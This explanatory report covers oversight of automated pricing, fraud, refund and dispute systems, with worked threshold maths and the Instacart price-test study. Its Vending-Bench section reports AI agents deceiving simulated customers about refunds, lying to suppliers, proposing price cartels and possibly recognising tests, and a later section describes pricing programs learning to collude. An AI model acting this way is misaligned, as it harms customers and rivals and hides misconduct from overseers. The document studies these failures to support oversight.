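# Oversight of automated pricing, fraud, refund and dispute decisions on consumer platforms

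## Which decisions platforms automate and what oversight of them means

Consumer platforms, such as online shops, marketplaces, travel sites and payment apps, set prices, accept or block payments, grant or refuse refunds, and resolve customer disputes. Software now does much of this work. An *automated operational decision* is a routine decision about a customer's money or account that software makes and carries out without a person approving the case.

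Businesses have used simple systems of this kind for decades, according to *Algorithms* (2021), a paper from the CMA, the UK's competition and consumer regulator. The amount of data firms hold about each customer and payment is newer, as is the *AI agent*, a language model that can write replies and also take actions, such as issuing a refund.

An automated decision can be wrong without anybody noticing, because the customer sees only her own case and the firm mostly looks at totals. Oversight is whatever lets someone notice and correct such a mistake.

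### One order, four decisions

Suppose a customer buys a pair of headphones for €80 from an online marketplace, and the wrong model arrives.

A pricing system may use costs, stock and rivals' prices, and it may also use data about the shopper. In January 2025 staff at the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, published initial findings from the documents of six companies, including suppliers of pricing tools. They found that retailers can use a person's location, demographics, browsing and shopping history, mouse movements on a page and items left in a cart. The suppliers had at least 250 clients. The examples in the findings were hypothetical, to protect trade secrets, and two of the five commissioners dissented from the release, so the findings are better evidence of what data the tools can use than of how often a given shopper pays more. With this data a system can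 change the listed price, offer a discount, or put more expensive products at the top of the search results. If the price is wrong, either the customer overpays, usually without knowing it, or the seller loses margin. A personalised price is not in itself a mistake, because, as the CMA points out, it can let a firm sell profitably to people who would never have paid the uniform price.

Next the customer enters her card details, and a fraud check runs on the payment. Stripe, which processes payments for millions of businesses, documents its check in unusual detail. Stripe's *Risk insights* lists some of the inputs: whether the cardholder's name matches the email address, how often earlier payments linked to that email address went through, the locations of the billing address, delivery address and internet connection, and which other payments used the same card. The system can let the payment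 through, block it, send it to a person for review, or ask the customer for extra proof of identity.

The rules determine who pays for a missed fraud. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* tells shops that they are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept. If the customer has passed an extra identity check, liability typically moves to the bank that issued the card, according to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, found that payment users bore 38% of card fraud losses in the European Economic Area in 2024, with the share ranging from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. When the system blocks an honest customer, the shop loses a sale and the customer goes without the purchase, but fraud statistics include neither loss.

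Suppose a customer pays €80 for headphones, receives the wrong pair and asks for her money back. A refund system needs the order and delivery records, her message, perhaps a photograph, and the rules that apply. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) explains that in Britain the system has to take account of statutory rights if goods are faulty, other rights if the customer has merely changed her mind, and any more generous terms in the shop's contract. These can differ in their time limits and in the amount due. The system can then pay, refuse, ask for the goods back first, pay without asking for them, or pass the case to an employee. A wrong decision could leave the customer without her €80 or make the seller pay a refund it doesn't owe. Under UK consumer law, a firm is responsible for what an AI agent does as it would be for an employee, even if another company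 built the agent.

If the system refuses, the customer can appeal to the platform or ask her bank to reverse the payment, which is called a *chargeback*. A person or an automated system then has to weigh the seller's records against her account of what happened. *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection*, a technical note by Riefa and Rivas for the UN's trade and development body, lists automated dispute resolution among the ways shoppers now meet AI. A dispute system can overturn the refusal, uphold it, or close the case. If it wrongly upholds the refusal, the customer is still €80 short and has used up the remedy that should have caught the earlier error. If it wrongly decides in her favour, the seller can be left without the goods or the money.

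One decision can also be an input to another. When a shop refunds a payment through Stripe and gives fraud as the reason, the customer's email address and card are added to the shop's default block lists. If an employee selects fraud by mistake, the customer's next order will be blocked, and anyone who investigates that order will find that the block list worked as designed.

### Rules, scores and agents

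Platforms use three kinds of system for these decisions, often in combination.

A fixed rule is an instruction, written by a person, to take a certain action when a certain condition holds. The examples in Stripe's documentation include blocking cards from outside the shop's own country, reviewing every payment above $1,000 on a prepaid card, and allowing everything that comes from the shop's call centre. Anyone who can read a rule can predict its result, but Stripe warns that a badly set rule can block many legitimate payments. For example, a rule against foreign cards will block many legitimate customers if the shop becomes popular abroad.

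A statistical model replaces the written condition with an estimate. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes a system that collects signals about the payment, the customer and the device, compares them with patterns in past honest and fraudulent payments, gives more weight to the more informative signals, such as a location mismatch, and produces a single score while the customer is still at the checkout. A *threshold*, the score at or above which a system acts, turns that score into a decision. Stripe's scores run from 0 to 99. By default, a payment at 65 or above counts as elevated risk but still goes through, while one at 75 or above counts as high risk and is blocked. Payments that score 74 and 75 therefore get different outcomes even though they are almost equally risky. The choice of threshold is a business decision, and Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* explains how a shop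 can set its own and test it on past payments.

An AI agent reads the customer's message and works out what to do. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one that Amazon's cloud division announced on 30 November 2026 for other companies' customer service. In a case like the headphones example, the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates the return address and issues the refund. An employee steps in only if the sum exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgment. This is a vendor's account of a new product, and its accuracy figure of above 90% is for recognising why a customer is calling, not for refunding the right people. Still, the step from advising to acting is a large one. In most consumer-facing AI so far, according to the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the software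 supported a decision while a person monitored and acted.

Real systems rarely belong to only one kind. Amazon's refund limit is a fixed rule that constrains an agent, and many of Stripe's rules depend on a fraud score. The distinction between rules, scoring models and agents matters most when something goes wrong, because each is checked differently. An engineer can find a bad rule by reading it, but can detect a bad scoring model only from statistics over many cases. An agent can misinterpret data or state falsehoods confidently, as the CMA warns, and it may answer the same question differently the next day, so someone competent has to check it by reading its exchanges with customers.

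### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

A fraud check can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an honest customer or valid claim that the system treats as fraudulent, and a *false negative* is a fraud that it lets through. The number of each depends on the quality of the system and on the *base rate*, which here is the share of all cases that are actually fraudulent.

For fraud the base rate is tiny. By number, about 0.015% of card payments in the EBA and ECB figures for 2024 were fraudulent, or 150 in a million. Imagine a check that stops 80% of fraud and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of honest payments (both percentages are illustrative). Over a million payments it produces this:

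| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 120 | 30 (false negatives) | 150 |
| Honest | 4,999 (false positives) | 994,851 | 999,850 |

The fraud check blocks 5,119 payments, of which about 2% are fraudulent, so it turns away roughly 42 honest customers for every fraud it stops. It is still right 99.5% of the time, but a system that blocked nothing would be right 99.985% of the time, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here.

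The European figure includes payments in physical shops, where card fraud is rarer, so an online shop will face a higher base rate. Even if the rate were ten times higher, the same check would still block about four honest customers for each fraud. Raising the threshold blocks fewer honest customers but lets more fraud through, and lowering it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the scores separate honest from fraudulent payments perfectly.

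### Why firms automate, and what scale does to a mistake

Firms have good reasons to accept this. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area came to €4.2 billion in 2024, 17% more than the year before, according to the EBA and ECB. A shop that made no checks would presumably attract more than its share of fraud.

Platforms also automate because of the volume of decisions. If people spent three minutes on each of a million decisions a day, the work would take 50,000 hours, or 6,250 people on eight-hour shifts, and few customers would wait three minutes at a checkout. The CMA gives the example of firms that reprice thousands of products in real time, with savings that they can pass on to customers. Software can also reduce repetitive work where employees stay in charge. An adviser at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue one discount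 code, and AI tools have since cut the company's case handling time by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

Software also applies rules consistently. Every customer gets the same returns period, whereas two employees might read the policy differently or be kinder to a polite customer. Employees make mistakes too, so a fair comparison sets the software's error rate against theirs rather than against zero.

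But automated systems are consistent in their mistakes too. An employee who misreads the returns policy gets it wrong only for the few dozen customers she deals with that day, and a colleague may get it right, whereas software repeats the misreading for every customer it applies to. An error rate of 0.5% on a million decisions a day produces 5,000 wrong decisions, or about 1.8 million a year. If each one costs a customer €20, the total is €100,000 a day, but hardly any of those 5,000 people has lost enough to spend an evening disputing the decision, let alone consult a lawyer. The CMA expects the harm to be greater where a firm with market power, or most of a market, relies on a single algorithm. If another shop uses the same faulty check, a customer can't avoid it by switching.

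### Four questions

Whether anyone catches those 5,000 mistakes depends on the arrangements around the software. Four questions test them:

1. Can anyone see the decision?
2. Can anyone learn whether it was right?
3. Can anyone stop the system?
4. Can the customer get the decision reversed?

Oversight is weak where the answer to one or more of these is no.

A firm can do well on one question and badly on the next. If Stripe's check had blocked the honest customer's payment in the headphones example, the shop could see the decision and the risk factors behind it, though Stripe stores those factors for no more than six months. It would be much harder for the shop to learn whether the block was right, because a payment that never happened cannot later turn out to be honest (a *missing outcome*). Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments, partly to measure its false positive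 rate, so it may know how often its checks fail while the shop does not.

Stopping the system is easier, at least for a rule that the shop wrote itself, because the shop can reduce the share of matching payments that the rule affects, down to none. However, only the account's owner, administrators and developers can create rules in Stripe's system, and the employee who answers complaints may not have one of these roles. For reversal, the shop can put the customer on an allow list, which prevents the same block in future but does not retry the payment. She has to order again, and she may already have bought her headphones elsewhere.

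A shop that automates fraud decisions needs someone who can see what its rules do and has the authority to change them. *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, reports that companies that buy algorithms often know little about their origins and limitations. When several firms are in the supply chain, it can also become unclear which of them is accountable. The paper adds that people who know too much about a system can game it. For that reason, a shop may keep its fraud rules private, and it can still oversee them.

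The CMA tells firms to keep a human in the loop who actively checks an agent's decisions, while the DRCF cautions that a human in the loop is not a foolproof safeguard. These positions are compatible because the phrase can mean an experienced employee who reads refund conversations every week and can rewrite the agent's instructions, or a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found that 87% called the option of reaching a human essential, though 50% thought service was easier when companies used generative AI. *Escalation*, the transfer of a case from the automated system to a person, gives customers that option, but it helps with a wrong refusal only if the person who picks up the case can change the outcome.

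## How targets for speed, cost and conversion shape decisions

An employee with the authority to reverse a wrong refusal will use it less often if her manager judges her by how little she pays out. Targets shape software in a similar way. Someone at the firm picks a number to improve, adjusts the thresholds, rules or instructions, and keeps the settings that give the best result. The numbers firms pick are mostly sensible, because heavy fraud losses can close a shop and a customer with a simple question would rather have an answer in one minute than in ten. But each number omits some of the harm a wrong decision causes, so a wrong decision can leave the number unchanged or even improve it.

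### What each measure omits

| Measure | What the firm counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Share of visitors who buy | Whether they overpaid or misunderstood the terms |
| Payment approval rate | Share of attempted payments that go through | Which refused payments were honest, and which approved ones were fraudulent |
| Fraud losses | Money the firm loses to fraud | Honest buyers who were blocked and left, and losses that fall on a bank or cardholder |
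| Handling time | Average minutes per customer contact | Whether the answer was right, and whether the customer had to come back |
| Containment rate | Share of customer contacts closed without reaching a person | Customers who gave up |
| Refund cost | Money paid out in refunds, plus postage and handling | Valid claims that the firm refused |

The containment rate is probably the easiest of these to improve by treating customers badly. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a shop's AI agent. It solves the problem for 700 of them, 150 give up, and 150 reach an employee. The containment rate is 85%, because it counts everyone who didn't reach an employee, including those who gave up. If the shop then hides the option to speak to an employee, and 100 more customers give up as a result, containment rises to 95% even though the agent solves no more problems. Small (2026), in *People ‘Hate’ AI Customer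 Service Chatbots*, argues that companies which measure success by deflecting customers end up trapping people in loops. Small offers no data on this, but a company could do it unintentionally by pursuing a higher containment rate.

Handling time can mislead in much the same way. If a customer has three hurried three-minute conversations instead of one careful eight-minute conversation that would have settled the case, the average time per conversation falls from eight minutes to three, but the total rises to nine. L'Oréal's 64% cut in case handling time saved work, but it doesn't show whether more customers got the right answer.

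Blocking more payments reduces a firm's fraud losses but also lowers its approval rate, so a manager who tracks both has a reason to avoid blocking too many or too few. Customer service often has no comparable measure to discourage wrongly refusing refunds. If an AI agent takes two minutes to wrongly refuse a refund for €80 headphones and the customer gives up, the shop records a short handling time, no refund cost and a contact handled without human staff. Correctly granting the refund would have cost the shop €80 and improved none of these figures.

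### Deriving the blocking threshold

The effect of leaving out a harm is easiest to calculate for a fraud check. Suppose a shop buys an item for $90 and sells it for $100, so an honest sale earns a margin *m* of $10. If the payment is fraudulent, the shop keeps no payment, loses the $90 item and owes a $10 fee, so its loss *L* is $100.

Call the probability of fraud *p*. If the shop lets the payment through, it can expect to lose *pL*. If it blocks the payment, it loses the margin whenever the customer is honest, which has probability 1 − *p*. The honest customer also suffers a further harm *h*, because she has to find the item elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price, or go without. Blocking does less damage than letting the payment through when

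*pL* > (1 − *p*)(*m* + *h*)

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p*(*L* + *m* + *h*) > *m* + *h*

so the shop should block when *p* is above

(*m* + *h*) / (*L* + *m* + *h*)

If the shop ignores *h*, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9%. If *h* is $40 and the shop counts it, the threshold is 50/150, or about 33%.

When a payment has between a 9% and 33% chance of being fraudulent, blocking it makes the shop more money but leaves the shop and its honest customers, taken together, worse off. If 100 payments each have a 20% chance of being fraudulent, about 20 are fraudulent and 80 are honest. By blocking them all, the shop avoids $2,000 in fraud losses and gives up $800 in margin, so it gains $1,200, while the 80 honest customers lose $3,200 in total. An auditor who compared these decisions with the shop's own targets would find nothing wrong, because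 the fraud estimates are accurate and the threshold maximises profit.

Few payments look this risky, but every honest customer a check blocks made one of them, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal to those customers.

A team inside the firm may count even fewer costs than the firm as a whole. The same formula gives its preferred threshold:

| Costs that count | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
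| Fraud losses only | 0% | Blocks every payment with any risk at all |
| Fraud losses and lost margin | 9% | Blocks many honest customers |
| Fraud losses, lost margin and harm to honest customers | 33% | Blocks only the riskiest payments |
| Lost margin only | 100% | Blocks nothing |

A whole shop can be in the last row when an extra identity check has moved liability for fraud to the customer's bank. The shop's own *L* is then close to zero, so it has little financial reason to block anything. The distortion can therefore favour fraudsters as well as hurt honest buyers. Fraud also causes trouble for the cardholder, which *L* doesn't include either. If that trouble is worth $50 per fraud, the best threshold for everyone except the fraudster falls from 33% to 25%, still well above the shop's 9%.

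All these dollar figures are illustrative, and *h* is the hardest to estimate because blocking a payment for the last train home could be much worse than blocking one for headphones. The formula also requires an actual probability of fraud, and a fraud score of 75 doesn't necessarily mean a 75% chance. It allows only two options, but a real shop can also ask for more proof of identity or have an employee review the payment, which should keep some honest customers from being blocked.

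The incentive is worse with refunds. A shop that blocks an honest buyer loses its own $10 margin, but a shop that refuses a valid refund claim keeps the customer's money. If refund cost were the only target, the best policy would be to refuse every claim. Shops are held back by the law and by the chance that the customer will complain, go to her bank or stop buying.

### An AI agent told to maximise profit

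Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, has built a simulation in which an agent faces this choice. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), tested whether a model could run a vending machine for a long time without losing track of orders, prices and fees. *Vending-Bench 2* adds suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late deliveries, and unhappy customers who demand refunds. The model starts with $500, has one simulated year, and is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

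Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, got the best score up to that time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it also lied to customers about refunds. In one case, the model had promised $3.50 to a simulated customer called Bonnie. In its written reasoning, it noted that it had never sent the money and considered telling her that the payment was on its way, but rejected that as dishonest. It then decided to pay, because answering more of her emails would cost more than $3.50. Finally, it reconsidered because "every dollar matters", and turned to finding cheaper suppliers.

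The point about emails was correct, because each action used up simulated time. The model was in effect weighing the cost of the refund against handling time, and it mentioned only briefly that it had promised Bonnie the money. If she gave up on the refund, the final balance would be $3.50 higher, which would slightly improve the score. Somebody had to read the model's reasoning and messages to find the evidence of dishonesty.

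The same model tried to fix prices. It told a competitor that it was already coordinating with another, and proposed that they all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Real companies that did this would break the law in most countries.

The model's instructions also include the phrase "do what it takes to maximize profits", which Anthropic calls unusually direct. The company is not certain how much this wording contributed to the conduct, but it advises developers to be more careful with such wording for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models. Measuring its effect would require running the same model with the wording changed.

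Newer models have behaved quite differently from one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs of each model and four games in which the three competed at the same location. Claude Opus 5 had earlier proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its competitive games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but still lied to suppliers and refused refunds to customers. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. A refused refund is weaker evidence of misconduct than a broken promise, since a shop may properly refuse a claim without merit.

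OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned the most, an average of $15,515, and never lied, according to Andon Labs. So a model given a profit target can come first without cheating. GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for. (Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.) A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. A company that looked only at profit and running costs would have good reason to pick Sol, and would not learn about the lying from those figures.

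These results show that a capable model with a profit-only target can break a promise to a customer without this being visible in its score. They don't establish how often agents do this in real shops. No real person lost money, and the model controlled an entire business, whereas a company's refund agent might follow a written policy with a spending limit. The model may also have recognised the test. Anthropic reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 4.6 on tasks unrelated to shops, the model could tell which of two conversations was a test 80% of the time. A model that believes it is playing a game might treat customers worse than it would in reality, or better because it suspects that someone is watching.

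In two experiments with real money, models went wrong in another way, by running businesses at a loss. In Project Vend, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, a modified version of Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start businesses of their own. All 15 listed businesses had lost between $18 and $503, and none had made more than four sales. Skill at making money in simulations evidently doesn't transfer easily to the real world, and ruthlessness may not either. An agent that customers can talk into anything will also make wrong refund decisions, but at the shop's expense rather than the customer's.

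### What customers report

Surveys cover real customers but use vaguer measures, such as whether people saw any benefit. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports that nearly one in five consumers who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. The survey covered more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, including Brazil, Japan, Germany and the US, in the third quarter of 2025, and the sample reflected each country's mix of ages, genders and incomes. Only some of these consumers had used AI for customer service, so the one-in-five figure comes from a smaller group.

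Qualtrics's own research institute carried out the survey, apparently at the company's expense. Qualtrics sells tools for measuring customer experience and AI agents for customer service, so it gains if companies conclude that their present systems are poor. This interest is a reason to be cautious about the word "fails" in the title, but not a reason to dismiss the numbers.

Reports of "no benefit" also don't measure wrong decisions. A customer may well report no benefit when an agent correctly refuses her invalid claim, and will probably report some if she receives a refund she isn't owed. A shopper who unknowingly overpaid has nothing to report. The comparison with other uses of AI is also uneven, because people usually contact customer service after something has gone wrong. More than four in five users still saw some benefit.

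Isabelle Zdatny, who wrote the underlying report, blames companies that deploy AI "to cut costs, not solve problems". She may be right, but consumers can describe only how a company treated them, not its motives. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that a sizeable minority of customers come away with nothing than of the reasons for it.

### When competition punishes a careless firm

Defenders of automation can reply that the market deals with much of this, because a shop that blocks honest buyers or refuses valid refunds will lose those customers to its rivals.

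Suppose one in four wrongly blocked customers never comes back, and each of those would have brought the shop $80 in future profit. Each wrongly blocked customer then costs the shop another $20 on average, and under the threshold formula the most profitable threshold rises from 9% to 30/130, or about 23%. If the expected loss of future profit were $40 per wrongly blocked customer, the shop would choose the 33% threshold on profit alone.

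There is some evidence that customers do react to bad experiences. In the Qualtrics survey, 47% of such experiences led people to spend less. Satisfaction, trust and loyalty improved most in industries where customers can easily switch, such as fast food and online retail, and more slowly in industries such as public utilities. This fits the argument, but the industries differ in many other ways, and the survey measured the whole customer experience rather than automated decisions.

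For competition to work, the customer has to notice the mistake and have somewhere better to go. Blocked payments at an online shop are a favourable case, because the buyer knows at once and can often order from another shop within minutes, unless that shop uses the same faulty check. Someone who paid too much because of a personalised price may never find out, so she has no reason to leave. A person whose payment account is frozen knows it but can't move the money elsewhere. A travel site that expects to see a customer only once has little future profit to lose.

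Competition can even reward shops for wrongly refusing refunds. Shoppers compare prices before they buy, but they learn how a shop handles refunds only when something goes wrong. A shop that refuses valid claims can use the savings to cut prices and draw customers away from a more careful rival, at least until its reputation suffers.

When customers leave, the firm may not learn why. Qualtrics found that after a bad experience only 29% of people tell the company directly, down 7.5 points since 2021, and 30% tell no one, up nine points. A manager who sees sales fall while fraud losses, refund costs and the containment rate all look good may well conclude that prices are too high.

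## Pricing: differences and errors that no single customer can see

A manager who suspects that prices are too high can test this with pricing software that shows different prices to different shoppers, estimates how sales respond, and sets the price based on that estimate.

Suppose a shop buys cereal at $3 a box and sells it for $4. The software splits 2,000 shoppers at random into two groups. In the group that sees $4.00, 100 people buy a box, and in the group that sees $4.40, 85 do. A price rise of 10% has cut sales by 15%, but profit per 1,000 shoppers has risen from $100 to $119. If sales keep falling at the same rate as the price *p* rises, every 1,000 shoppers will buy 250 − 37.5*p* boxes, and the profit is

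(*p* − 3)(250 − 37.5*p*)

This is highest at about $4.83, where it comes to $126. The shop might charge everyone $4.83 straight away, or test that price first.

The calculation could easily be wrong. With groups of this size, chance alone often produces a gap of a dozen buyers. If the true number at $4.40 is 70 rather than 85, the higher price earns only $98 and the shop should have stayed at $4. $4.83 is also above the range the shop tested. And a short test misses customers who notice a few weeks later that their groceries have become expensive and go elsewhere.

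A price can be wrong only if it differs from the one the shop would have chosen with better data, or from what the law allows. No later event exposes such an error, because a box of cereal has no true price, whereas a blocked payment was either honest or fraudulent even if nobody ever learns which.

### Why two shoppers see different prices

| Practice | Cause of the difference | Example |
|---|---|---|
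| Random price test | Chance put the shoppers in different groups | Cereal at $4.00 and $4.40 in the same store at the same minute |
| Demand-based price | The shoppers looked at different times | A taxi fare that goes up in the rush hour |
| Personalised price | The company holds different data about each shopper | A higher fare for someone with no rival taxi app on her phone |

The taxi app example comes from a policy statement that the FTC proposed in August 2026. Willkie (2026), a law firm's compliance bulletin, lists other examples from the statement, including a hotel that raises its rate for a traveller attending a funeral and a food delivery company that charges more when its data suggest that a customer can't easily leave home. These examples are hypothetical, like those in the agency's 2025 findings.

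A company can use discounts to personalise what customers pay without changing the listed price. For example, a shop might list an item at $4.40 for everyone but give a 40-cent coupon only to shoppers who live near a rival store. The company can then truthfully say that it never uses personal data to set item prices, even though its customers pay different amounts because of personal data.

A customer can sometimes detect a demand-based price by checking again an hour later. If the price is personalised or part of a random test, she may see the same figure again and would need to compare it with the price another customer is shown. In a letter to the grocery delivery company Instacart, the House Oversight Committee (2026) points out that customers rarely know what data a company holds about them, what their price depends on, or what others pay.

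### The Instacart study

Instacart, which lets customers order from supermarkets for delivery or collection, handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments for shops. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes a test in September 2025 in which several hundred volunteers looked at the same groceries on Instacart at the same time and compared their screens. Groundwork, a think tank, recruited them with the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union.

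The researchers ran five tests, four by video conference and one in a conference room in Washington. In each, they helped volunteers add the same 18 to 20 items from the same store to their carts, and the volunteers then took screenshots without buying anything. Altogether, 437 people sent in prices. The researchers discarded incomplete or incorrect submissions, such as those with the wrong size of cereal box, and analysed the remaining 193.

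About 74% of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The differences partly cancelled out over a whole basket, because a shopper with a high price for one item could have a low price for another:

| Store | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Gap |
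|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

Groundwork Collaborative puts the average variation at about 7%. In November another 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

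The volunteers were not representative of American shoppers, and the researchers discarded more than half of the submissions. Both problems could distort the share of people who saw each price, but they can't explain why the same eggs had five prices at the same moment.

The researchers also checked for personalised pricing by comparing the prices shown to people of different ages, races, genders and incomes, and to frequent and new Instacart users. They found only small differences that could have been chance. This supports Instacart's statement that it assigned people at random, but doesn't prove it, because 193 people spread over five tests are too few to reveal a small difference between groups, and the researchers didn't collect shopping histories in the Safeway tests.

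Every shopper at a Washington Safeway saw ketchup priced at $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price next to it was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. The discount therefore looked larger to some shoppers than to others, and comparing receipts wouldn't have revealed this because the price paid was the same.

### Testing the $1,200 estimate

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that price differences of this size could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7% of $17,424, the amount four adults spend on groceries in a year based on Instacart's figure of $363 each per month.

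The 7% appears to be roughly the gap between the highest and lowest baskets, so $1,200 is the difference between a household that gets the highest prices all year and one that always gets the lowest. Whether any such household exists depends on how often Instacart reassigned people to different prices, which a single-day test can't show.

In North Canton, nearly 63% of shoppers saw one of two totals near the lowest, 21% saw $87.91, and 13% saw the top total of $90.47. The average shopper there paid about 2% more than those who got the lowest total, or around $350 a year on annual spending of $17,424. If the platform drew new groups every week, about two-thirds of households would end the year within roughly $60 of that average, and practically none would have had the top price every week. If households instead stayed in the same group all year, one in the highest-priced group could pay $1,200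 more than one in the lowest-priced group. Shoppers in the study fell into groups with identical prices for every item, so one assignment may have covered a whole basket, which makes the length of an assignment even more important.

It's also unclear which price to use as the baseline. At the Seattle Safeway, 8% of shoppers got the lowest total, and Groundwork Collaborative concludes that the other 92% would have paid more for the same groceries. But if the lowest total was a temporary price cut for a few, some of the 92% paid the normal price. One box of crackers there cost $4.89 for 62% of shoppers and less for everyone else, which looks more like a discount for the minority than a surcharge for the majority. Working out what the tests cost shoppers would require the prices from before the tests began.

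So $1,200 is best read as an upper limit for a household that buys all its groceries from stores running such tests. The estimate also leaves out the lasting effect of a test, which may matter more than the test itself. Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise a shop's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. If a test leads a shop to raise a price, every customer then pays the higher price, and volunteers can no longer find a difference.

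### Instacart's defence, and the investigations

Instacart replied in *The Truth About Pricing Tests on Instacart* that critics had confused short random tests with demand-based and personalised pricing. In the tests, some customers temporarily saw a price slightly above the previous one and others saw one slightly below it, and the retailer learned where a price cut would attract the most buyers. Instacart says that retailers control their item prices and that it doesn't let them use personal data to set those prices. Target was an exception, because Instacart added its own charge to Target's public prices and was testing how large that charge should be.

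Instacart calls the $1,200 figure "completely wrong". It objects that short tests are an unsound basis for a year-long projection, which is a reasonable objection for the reasons above. Its complaint that the researchers used "a single, atypical basket" is weaker, because they used two shopping lists at five stores. Instacart has the records that would settle the dispute, but it did not give its own estimate in its reply.

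Shoppers could hardly have consented to the tests, since Instacart told retailers in its marketing that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". It also described the price changes as negligible for any one shopper. According to FOX 5 NY's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, retailers had been able to run the tests since 2023, so the tests may have gone on for about two years before outsiders measured them.

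On 22 December 2025, less than two weeks after the study appeared, Instacart ended all item price tests. Instacart promises in *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart* that two families who shop for the same items at the same store at the same time will now see the same prices. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands can also still test promotions and discounts on customers (*Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*). Instacart had earlier said that brands may use behavioural data to decide who gets a discount, so two families can see the same listed price and still pay different amounts.

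The official investigations have not yet produced public findings. In December 2025, the FTC demanded information about Eversight (Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). The $60 million in refunds that Instacart agreed to that week concerned delivery fees and subscriptions. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart for its agreements with retailers and brands and asked it to explain how it chose people for the tests. The attorney general also questioned whether Instacart's notices met the state's disclosure law. Instacart replied that it complies fully (Godoy, 2026). No further step by New York is public.

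On 28 October 2026 the FTC opened a broader study. It ordered Instacart, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Delta, United, JetBlue, Target and Walmart to document the data and tools behind their prices, and in some cases behind what they pay gig workers. Their answers are due 45 days after they receive the order, or about mid-December. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, notes that this is a market study in which the FTC isn't accusing any of the nine of breaking the law. The study could establish how often personal data changes a price, because the orders go to companies that may use pricing tools rather than to the tools' suppliers.

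### High prices without an agreement

Volunteers who compare the prices on their screens can discover that one of them is paying more. The comparison would not reveal a price that is high for everyone because rival shops' pricing programs have stopped undercutting each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines *autonomous algorithmic collusion* as prices or profits above the competitive level that algorithms produce without being designed to collude.

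Take two shops that sell similar products, each of which costs the shop $1. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a standard demand formula in which customers lean towards the cheaper shop and some buy from neither. For 100 customers it gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Profit of shop A | Profit of shop B |
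|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.70 | $33.70 |
| A charges $1.66, B charges $1.92 | $41.20 | $20.10 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither shop can earn more by changing its price alone. At $1.92, the two shops together earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. Shop A could earn another $7.50 by cutting its price to $1.66, but if B responds and both fall to $1.47, A earns $11.40 less per round than at $1.92 until prices recover, so even one such round cancels the gain. Two pricing programs that have learned this from experience will keep their prices high without communicating.

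Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn to collude on prices. Each program set the price for one of two competing shops. It kept a table of the long-run profit it could expect from every possible price, given the prices both shops had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and updated the estimate based on the profit that followed. Their profits ended up roughly 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both prices climbed back over the next several rounds.

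Critics doubted this would happen in a real market. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, or about a year for a shop that changes its price every minute. A rival who understood such a program could also exploit it.

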